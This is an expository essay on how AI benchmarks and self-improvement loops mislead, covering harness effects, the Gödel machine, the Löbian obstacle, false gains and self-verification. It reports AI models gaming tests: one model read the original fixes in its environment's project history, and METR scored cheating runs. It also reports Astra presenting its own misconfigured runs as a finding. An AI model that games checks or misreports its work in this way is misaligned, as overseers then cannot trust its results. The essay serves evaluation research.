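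The corrected Tier 4 was soon saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on it. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show whether one is better than another. A loop that relies on a saturated benchmark no longer has a useful signal, and the few remaining failures may be errors in the test.

Harder tasks can make a benchmark informative again. Epoch also tests models on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty but 17 per cent at the highest. Because the game is nearly ten years old, the models' training data probably included a great deal about it, so Epoch also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's highest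 difficulty, which is easier than the original's. It had not simply relied on advice about the old game, though some of that advice may have carried over because the two games are similar.

### The same model under different conditions

Even when every task is sound, a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch changed only the harness on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5's score changed by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both changes exceed the six-point gain that had prompted OpenAI's audit.

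Smaller choices also affect scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the wording of the prompt and a setting that controls the randomness of its answers. The choice of company running an openly available model made a much larger difference. Epoch tested GLM-4.6 through 15 such services and recorded scores from less than 40 to around 80 per cent. Some services cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, so scores obtained through them reflected the faults of the service as well as the ability of the model.

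GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can contribute to a score. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working text.

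Both scores can be legitimate. A customer who will use Astra with those features may care more about the higher one, but comparing Astra with other developers' models requires the standard harness. MindStudio, an AI software vendor, objects that OpenAI's launch chart placed the 99.9 per cent score beside scores that older models had achieved under less favourable conditions. A developer who changes a model and its harness at the same time cannot credit the whole gain to the model.

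Comparisons of scores should also include the time each system takes. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. From the scores alone, a reader might suspect that Astra scored higher because it worked longer.

Comparisons between companies often use less consistent test conditions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. OpenAI ran the two models at different effort settings, and Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The organisers had excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model replaced Fable. The lead may be real, but its size depends partly on the excluded tasks.

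Outside evaluators can check their set-up before trusting their results. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* first reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 and documented the hardware used. These steps make its comparisons between models easier to trust, though they can't fix a faulty task.

### When a model cheats

A gap in a test harness can expose the answers to the model. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. Its test environment contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the bug report, and the model read the original fixes there. The scoring program counted these solutions as successes because it was designed to check only whether the final code passed the tests.

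An evaluator who finds a model cheating has to decide how to count it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending only on how it counted cheating.

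An evaluator can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Counting it as a failure gives the lowest horizon, and counting it as a success gives the highest. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know, not on the data. An employer considering the model for a job needs to know how often it does the work as asked, so cheating should count as failure. A security team may want to know what the model can achieve by any means, so successful cheating should count as success. Leaving the runs out is meant to show what the model could do honestly, but it can mislead if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot otherwise do.

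Somebody also has to decide what counts as cheating. Reading the official fix clearly does, but code that handles only the examples in the instructions is harder to classify, since the instructions rarely forbid it. METR called its June figures not robust. In May it had said that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is another reason not to trust the two higher figures.

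### From test scores to real work

A benchmark can have correct answers and honest scores and still not measure the ability its name suggests. The Decoder also cites a study of 445 papers on benchmarks, which found that nearly all had weaknesses in their definitions, choice of tasks or statistics. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares usual benchmarking practice to searching under a streetlight, because researchers tend to test whatever is easiest to measure.

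Realistic work is harder to score. One approach is to list each task's requirements in a rubric and count how many the output meets. The result depends heavily on whether partial success counts. The Decoder describes a test of 91 knowledge-work tasks in which Claude Fable 5 came first but met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Such a model may be very helpful to a user who can finish an incomplete draft, but it would be close to useless to a company that wants to send its output straight to clients.

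The Remote Labor Index uses the stricter standard. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from an initial 2.5 per cent to roughly 16 per cent eight months later. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1.

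The organisers tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, and current AI agents also do this kind of work badly.

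*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the work of Epoch's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work.

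That was still not good enough to use without correction. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only whether the report contained a clear finding might have accepted it. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer's version was clean and simple.

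The average does not measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The researchers also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test difficult, but the score can then stay the same while AI takes on more of the job.

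On 17 November 2026, Epoch published a second trial, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees, even though two of them held the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The best available model may still not be good enough for a particular job. Epoch's staff chose both the tasks and the standard, so the result may not hold for other employers.

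### The case for fixed tests

Despite these faults, the main advantage of benchmarks is that a fixed test is separate from the model being tested, so changing the model's parameters does not change the answer key. Contamination weakens this separation because the answers can enter the model through its training data, but evaluators can check for leaked answers and write new tasks.

A fixed test also stays the same long enough for people to find its faults. OpenAI's engineers could show which line of the pyreverse tests rejected correct code. After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch ran some earlier models on the new version so their scores could be compared with those of newer ones. A company that had relied on users' votes could not as easily ask the same people again. Such checks are still far from routine. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's latest reviews of benchmarks, one passed,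 three were flawed, and four came with too little information for a verdict.

Many tests together are also more informative than one, because a fault in any one benchmark affects the total less. Scores on different tests tend to rise together. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on both Epoch's general index and its cybersecurity index, although some of the cybersecurity scores rested on only a few tests. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Which of them counts as better therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets.

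Tests can also agree for a misleading reason, such as training aimed at popular public benchmarks in general. Held-out tasks can help check for this. Mercor, a data vendor, used them with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. It compared models on the public version and on its own extended version, which included tasks it had held back.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's held-out version |
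|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model did worse on the held-out version, perhaps because it is harder, but difficulty alone would not readily explain why Fable 5 moved from last place to first. That change could have come from training aimed at the public tasks or from a different mix of work in Mercor's version. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate. A loop that selected among these five models by their public scores would have kept Grok 4.6 and discarded Fable 5.

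## What can be proved about a system that judges its own changes

Raters and benchmarks test a system on a sample of cases, so a change can do well on those cases and badly on the rest. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow. A program that could prove a change to its own code was an improvement would therefore seem to need no other judge. Logicians and computer scientists have worked out how such a program could operate and what it could never prove about itself. More recent results concern self-improvement loops that rely on imperfect scores, as almost all real ones do.

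### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other, a proof searcher, looks for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is useful.

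Usefulness means higher utility, u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved this statement about a moment shortly ahead:

u(switch to the new code) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

Suppose a machine has a million steps left to run and earns one point for each task it finishes. Each task takes ten steps, and a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install would cut this to five. If the machine found no other rewrite, keeping the current code would earn 100,000 points and switching would earn 199,800. The machine only needs to prove which total is larger, so it does not have to calculate either one.

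The right-hand side of the condition includes the value of anything that further searching might find. A rewrite that deleted the proof searcher would therefore have to make up for every later improvement it ruled out. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for another. His theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, so they never lead to a contradiction.

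The designer supplies those axioms, which describe the hardware, the starting code, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function. In the example, they would have to guarantee that new tasks keep arriving. The machine could make a provably useful rewrite that harmed its owner if that guarantee were false, or if it earned points for tasks finished badly. The machine can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement scores higher under the current one, so it has no separate standard for judging its goal.

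A Gödel machine must also ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber's answer, that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists, underrates people, who routinely accept changes based on test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later program that rewrites its own code, also relies on test scores instead of proofs.

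### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 manuscript on self-modifying AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out a deeper difficulty, which they called the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb. A set of axioms is sound if everything it proves is true. A machine that reasons from a set of axioms S would like to rely on this rule for any statement A:

If S proves A, then A is true.

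Löb proved in 1955 that the rule "if S proves a statement, then the statement is true" is almost useless to the proof system S itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement. So a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove the rule only for statements it can already prove.

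The argument uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself and means "if S proves L, then A is true". Assume that S can prove the rule for A, which is that if S proves A, then A is true. If S proved L, it could check that proof to establish that it proves L, and then combine this fact with L to prove A. S can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if it proves L, it also proves A. With the rule, S can then prove that if it proves L, A is true. This is the sentence L, so S has proved L, and A follows by the same reasoning as before.

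If A is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the rule amounts to the claim that S is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) applies this to a machine that may act only once it has verified A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine can then conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

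A designer can fix this case by also letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable. But the machine might instead prove that A is either true or provable, without proving which. Either possibility should permit the action, but the machine's instructions require a proof of one specific statement or the other.

It is even harder for a machine to approve a successor that will replace it. The successor will act independently, so the machine has to approve in advance every conclusion the successor might reach. If both reason from the same axioms, the machine must prove those axioms sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. It can prove that some weaker systems are sound, but if each generation trusted only a weaker one, the machines would lose reasoning power with every replacement.

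The obstacle also casts doubt on one of Schmidhuber's examples. He suggests that a Gödel machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worth the time. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they support are useful, which depends on the machine's axioms being sound. The obstacle has less effect on rewrites whose benefit does not depend on later proofs.

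### Partial solutions

Weaver weakens what the machine has to prove. He adds the concept of assertibility, which means roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring A from the assertibility of A. It can then prove that all its theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem, which concerns truth. The designer then lets the machine act on any statement it has proved assertible. Weaver shows that if the original axioms are sound, the enlarged system will never prove a false statement of arithmetic or prove that one is assertible. The machine cannot prove that those axioms are sound, so its designer still has to accept this on other grounds.

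Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of machines in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", and he admits the same of his own. In his version, each machine accepts its successor because the successor must meet a slightly stricter condition, but the conditions depend on numbers that are never given definite values. He doubts that the problem has an ordinary solution as currently posed. A more modest option is to let the new machine prove theorems but not act on them, which could mean limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

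A machine could also trust its successors unconditionally, without any proof, but this creates a different problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it always trusts its future self to do it. The paper also notes that the positive results cover only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility.

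Other researchers have changed the logic or stopped requiring proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers procedures that use arguments short of proof to estimate whether a claim is true. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent such a procedure from trusting itself, but it is not yet clear how one would work.

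*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the obstacle to today's systems. It replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and treats the obstacle as constraining self-improvement without making it impossible. This is a fair reading, because although Löb's theorem prevents a system from completely guaranteeing its own reasoning, the system can still test a successor, and people can still accept the system's axioms for other reasons.

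### How useless changes get accepted

Testing also has mathematical limits. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, start with a loop in which every proposal is exactly as good as the original system. Each version's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the loop accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current version. The errors are independent, follow the same distribution and never produce a tie.

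Under these assumptions, each version scored so far is equally likely to have the highest score. The first proposal competes only with the original system, so its chance of acceptance is 1/2. The next has a chance of 1/3, and the 99th has a chance of 1/100. The expected number of acceptances among 99 proposals is the sum of these chances:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The loop will therefore accept about four changes, each scoring higher than the last, although the system gets no better or worse.

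The size of the false gain depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose the loop scores 100 versions, each on a fresh draw of 500 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 50 per cent. The standard error, or the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are bell-shaped, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be 2.51 standard errors above the true rate. On average, the loop will report a gain of about 5.6 points and an audit on new tasks will find no gain.

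| Useless proposals scored | Expected acceptances | Expected false gain with 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.4 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 7.2 points |

The false gain depends on the total number of candidates the loop scores, however it divides them into rounds. Scoring each candidate on four times as many tasks would halve the false gain. Companies that enter several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score benefit from the same effect.

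Most real loops reuse one set of tasks, so the errors are correlated. For example, if the set happens to be easy, every version scores too high on it. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all versions and the rest is independent, the false gain falls by half, to about 2.8 points, but the loop still accepts 4.2 useless proposals on average. If the errors are identical, it accepts none. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat their result as a reference point and do not claim it as an upper or lower limit for real loops.

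A developer can measure the false gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, since any improvement it then reports must come from selection. The loop can also require a larger lead before accepting a change. But if it compares each proposal with the original system, a margin that a useless proposal clears only one time in 40 will still let through two or three of 99 useless proposals on average. A reliable rule therefore has to limit errors over the whole run.

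### Reusing test data safely

Creating fresh tasks for every decision would take a lot of resources, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse old ones without letting a loop adapt to their peculiarities. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, limits what a developer learns from each test. It compares a version's result on the training data with its result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the held-out result with random noise added. The protection lasts only for a limited number of these noisy held-out results.

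The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Contestants therefore cannot build up a lead from tiny random gains, and they learn very little about the hidden answers from a failed entry.

It is uncertain how much protection a loop needs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies of the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet and of competitions on the website Kaggle, which found less harm from reuse than worst-case theory predicts. An automatic loop that makes thousands of closely related submissions could come closer to the worst case than human contestants do.

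Sun and colleagues adapted these ideas to self-improving systems in a rule called REUSE. The rule promotes a new version to replace the current one only under conditions that control the error accumulated over many decisions on the same data. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the share of false promotions in Sun and colleagues' live experiments fell from as much as 20.7 per cent under existing frameworks to zero. This is a strong result if the rule also accepted real improvements, since a rule that rejected everything would make no false promotions either.

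### When the judge and the auditor share a bias

These methods protect against chance errors, but a judge that consistently prefers the wrong thing will go on preferring it however many tasks it sees. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore divide the judge's error into random noise and a systematic bias, b. The auditor shares a fraction of this bias, λ. If the auditor's errors are unrelated to the bias, λ is 0, and if the developer uses the same judge in the same way for the audit, λ is 1. The error in the audit is then

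expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × (average b at the end − b at the start)

Suppose a judge overrates confident writing, which adds 2 points to the original system's score. The loop makes the system more confident, so the bias grows to 10 points, while the system's true quality rises by only 1 point. The judge reports a gain of 9 points. An auditor that shares half the bias reports 5, and one that shares none of it reports 1. If the bias had been 10 points both before and after the change, it would have cancelled out, and all three would have reported the correct gain.

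The error builds up as the loop runs. If every accepted change adds at least half a point of bias, no change removes any, and λ is 0.5, then 20 accepted changes will inflate the audited gain by at least 5 points.

The formula requires the judge and the auditor to score on the same scale, or on scales with a fixed conversion between them. It also assumes that the rest of the auditor's error averages zero for every version the loop might select. Using a single λ is also a simplification, because an auditor might share a judge's bias toward long answers but not its weakness at arithmetic.

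Choosing an auditor from another company does not make λ zero. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model's own judge learned to accept wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too. Conversely, the same model may share less of its earlier bias when given a different prompt.

To estimate λ, a developer needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answers, a set of correctly labelled examples, or an expert panel whose members' agreement the developer has measured. For essays or research plans, the developer may have only more judges, which may not be independent.

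Scores from different rounds also stop being comparable when a loop rewrites its own judge. They can rise because the outputs have improved or because the new judge is more lenient. Testing each new judge against a fixed outside reference makes the judges comparable, but the developer still has to rescore the old outputs before comparing them with the new ones.

### A better improver or an easier starting point

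A claim of recursive self-improvement usually means that a system has become not only better but also better at improving itself, so that later changes come more easily or bring larger gains. The improver is the part of the loop that proposes changes, such as the instructions a coding agent follows to edit its own program. To find out whether the improver has become better, a developer has to separate its contribution from the contribution of the system it changes.

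Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. The loop applies its earlier improver to A and gains 0.1, and later applies a newer one to B and gains 0.8.

| Starting system | Gain with the earlier improver | Gain with the later improver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Unknown |
| B | Unknown | 0.8 |

The later gain is larger by 0.7, but the loop's record fits two explanations equally well. One is that B is easier to improve and the choice of improver makes no difference. In that case, the earlier improver would also have gained 0.8 from B, and the later one would have gained only 0.1 from A. The other is that the later improver is better and the starting system makes no difference. The two missing values would then be swapped, with the earlier improver gaining 0.1 from B and the later one gaining 0.8 from A.

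If the system's state completely determines which improver the loop uses, repeating the run does not help, because every run leaves the same two cells empty. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove this for any number of runs from any starting points. Randomness in the loop can sometimes pair the same system with different improvers, which would supply some of the missing information. But loops that change their improver only through their own accepted changes are close to the case in the proof.

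A and B have equal scores in the example, so matching systems by their scores would not solve the problem. Wang, Piękos and colleagues similarly found, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, that a coding agent's score on a programming benchmark did not reliably predict its potential for further improvement by editing its own code.

A swap test checks whether a system's later improver is better than its earlier one. A developer makes two copies of the same starting system, applies the earlier improver to one and the later improver to the other with the same budget, and audits both results. In MetaRSI, one of the systems that Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy and the updated improver added 7.2. This is direct evidence that the updated improver is better, at least for that starting system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 studies that claimed a better improver,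 but only four had run a swap test with equal budgets.

More of the studies compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. It does not show that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because the two loops are soon working on different systems. Showing that the gains compound would require a series of swap tests in which the improver's advantage keeps growing.

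A swap test also works only if the developer can separate the improver from the system it improves. If one set of parameters does both jobs, replacing the improver also replaces the system. The developer can still have the old and new models improve the same outside object, such as a separate program, but that measures a somewhat different ability.

### When the outside signal disappears

Hector Zenil's *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) examines a model that receives no outside information and learns only to imitate its own output. With unlimited output to learn from, the model stays unchanged, because the distribution that best fits its output is the one that produced it. With limited output, it may collapse, losing more and more of its original variety.

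An answer that a model gives once in 1,000 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that copied the sample exactly would never give that answer again. Each further round of copying can remove more rare answers but cannot restore those already lost.

Outside data can prevent this if enough of it keeps arriving. Suppose 10 per cent of each round's training data comes from outside and the samples are very large. The gap between the model's answers and the outside data then shrinks by a tenth each round and eventually closes. But if the outside share halves every round, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the gap will never shrink by even a fifth in total.

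Filtering the output is enough to break the assumption of pure imitation, because the model then learns from a different mix of answers than it produced. Suppose 50 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 49 per cent are wrong in ordinary ways and 1 per cent are wrong in a way the judge cannot detect. The judge accepts 80 per cent of the correct answers, 40 per cent of the ordinary mistakes and all of the undetectable ones. After each round, the model reproduces exactly the mix the judge accepted.

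With these invented numbers, 92 per cent of the answers are correct after six rounds. But the undetectable mistakes have been multiplying faster than the correct answers, and after 20 rounds only 37 per cent are correct. The judge's approval rate rises throughout, from 61 to 93 per cent. Yang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in experiments that rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Performance improved at first and then suddenly collapsed.

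Zenil acknowledges that the result covers only pure imitation. Outside data, corrections, tools, reward models and feedback from the environment all change how the model updates, and each needs its own analysis. The paper's subtitle nevertheless claims that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis (building explicit models or programs). That result alone cannot support so broad a claim, because most working loops do not rely purely on imitation.

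Chen, Wang and Qu report in their survey that almost every new system that revises its own output bases its criticism on something external, such as running code, searching documents or using a solver. Among the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined most closely, 20 included the system's own judgment in the development signal, though often alongside other evidence. Eight let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests without reporting any fixed outside reference. Those eight are closer to Zenil's case, but his theorem does not apply to them if the evaluator still receives new information from the world.

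## Tests of whether models can find their own mistakes

A model benefits from filtering its own output only if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this benefit as the average quality of the answers a model accepts minus the average quality of all the answers it writes, and call it the generation-verification gap.

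Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then grades every answer, accepting 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. That makes 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64 per cent of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 24 percentage points. If the model had accepted 80 per cent of both kinds, 40 per cent of the accepted answers would be right, the same as before, and the gap would be zero. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, and the model accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then

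gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p

The gap shrinks when most answers are already right. With the same acceptance rates, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would reach 96 per cent, a gap of 6 points. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the room for improvement. This gives 40 per cent in the first case (24 of 60 points) and 60 per cent in the second (6 of 10).

The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. With a suitable grading method, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. When one model graded another's answers, the gap was larger for stronger graders and smaller for stronger writers, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

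### Why checking is easier for some tasks

In a four-by-four sudoku, every row, column and box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 once. Checking a finished grid takes 12 inspections, while solving one may take a lot of trial and error. As grids get larger, the known methods of solving them become impractical, but checking stays quick. Similarly, a few seconds of automatic testing can reject a program that took hours to write.

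Some models can't reliably check their own answers even when the check is easy. Song and colleagues gave models 288 small sudokus. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8 per cent, and filtering out the answers it judged wrong raised this by 17 points. The version with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1 per cent, and filtering brought no improvement. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues suggested that training data contains many worked checks of mathematics but few of sudoku.

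Factual questions have no such procedure. A model that never learned who won a match cannot work it out by reasoning longer. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and its gap was less than one percentage point.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a large difference between recalling and recognising facts in newer models. When they asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed a score, the model accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because a guess would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an exact score.

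The researchers also supplied the false scores. If GPT-5.4 rejected its own wrong scores as well as it rejected these, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent. But a model's own mistake is an answer that was already probable for it, so it may be much harder to reject than an invented one. This difference may partly explain why the results disagree with those of Song and colleagues, who had models grade their own answers.

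To see where the difference comes from, Davidson and colleagues taught eight smaller models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and when they were later trained on other subjects, they could still recognise it for longer than they could state it. After retraining on a changed fact, they gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had a similar weakness with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A model with this weakness could easily approve an out-of-date figure when checking a report. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve their checking overall.

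Open-ended arguments are harder still, because there is often no agreed measure of quality for calculating a gap. A model can check an argument's spelling or whether its quotations match a source, but finding a false assumption may require the same knowledge that would have prevented the mistake.

### Asking a model to review its answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a simple form of self-checking. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for mistakes, and then answered again using that review. It could review and revise its answer up to twice. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

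| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews, unaided | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models could produce better answers on a second attempt but could not identify which answers needed one. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its mathematics answers, it changed right ones to wrong more often than wrong ones to right. The common-sense test was multiple choice, and its wrong options often sounded relevant, so asking the model to look for problems could push it towards one of them. The version of the experiment that stops revision at the right answer also rewards guessing on a multiple-choice test, because the model has fewer options left once its first choice is ruled out.

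Some of the declines are small. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 mathematics questions, so its fall of 6.5 points amounts to 13 answers. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 91.5 to 90.0 per cent, a difference of three answers. Llama-2's fall from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

Huang and colleagues also found that earlier reports of success had often used unfair comparisons. Reviewing an answer takes extra computing, which a model could instead use to answer several times and take the most common answer. When both methods used nine answers, this vote scored 88.2 per cent on school mathematics, while a debate among copies of the same model scored 83.0. In another case, the instructions for the review had described the task more fully than the original question did. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the question, the first answers scored 81.8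 per cent, and reviewing them reduced the score to 75.1.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this finding, reporting that self-correction works if the review question is neutral and the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, is zero. The paper covers four models and six sets of questions and gives no error bars. Huang and colleagues had already tried these conditions with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, using a prompt that told the models to assume the answer could be correct or incorrect, and accuracy still fell. Together, the results suggest that the effect of a review depends heavily on the model and the wording.

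Models that correct themselves while still working on an answer provide stronger evidence of a change. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models could recover from errors inserted into their chains of reasoning, including models without special training in reasoning. An inserted error may still be easier to notice than one's own, for the same reason that a made-up basketball score may be easier to reject.

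### Repeating the review

A model that benefits from reviewing its own answers once may not keep improving by doing so. Song and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen models on the answers the models had accepted. On school mathematics, the gap in accuracy between accepted answers and all answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many answers was correct fell. The models had apparently rejected some rare correct answers and then stopped producing them. Part of the smaller models' improvement in the first round came from learning to present answers in the required format.

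Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with an equation. They compare the model's ordinary answers with the ones it selects after grading several, and assume that the difference between them, G, drives the improvement. As the ordinary answers catch up, there is less left to gain:

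G(t) ≈ δe^(−ct) + G∞

Here t is the amount of training, δ is the part of the initial gap that training removes, c sets how fast that part disappears, and G∞ is the part that remains. If the removable part halved every round and the first gain was 8, the next three would be 4, 2 and 1, and the total gain could never exceed 16.

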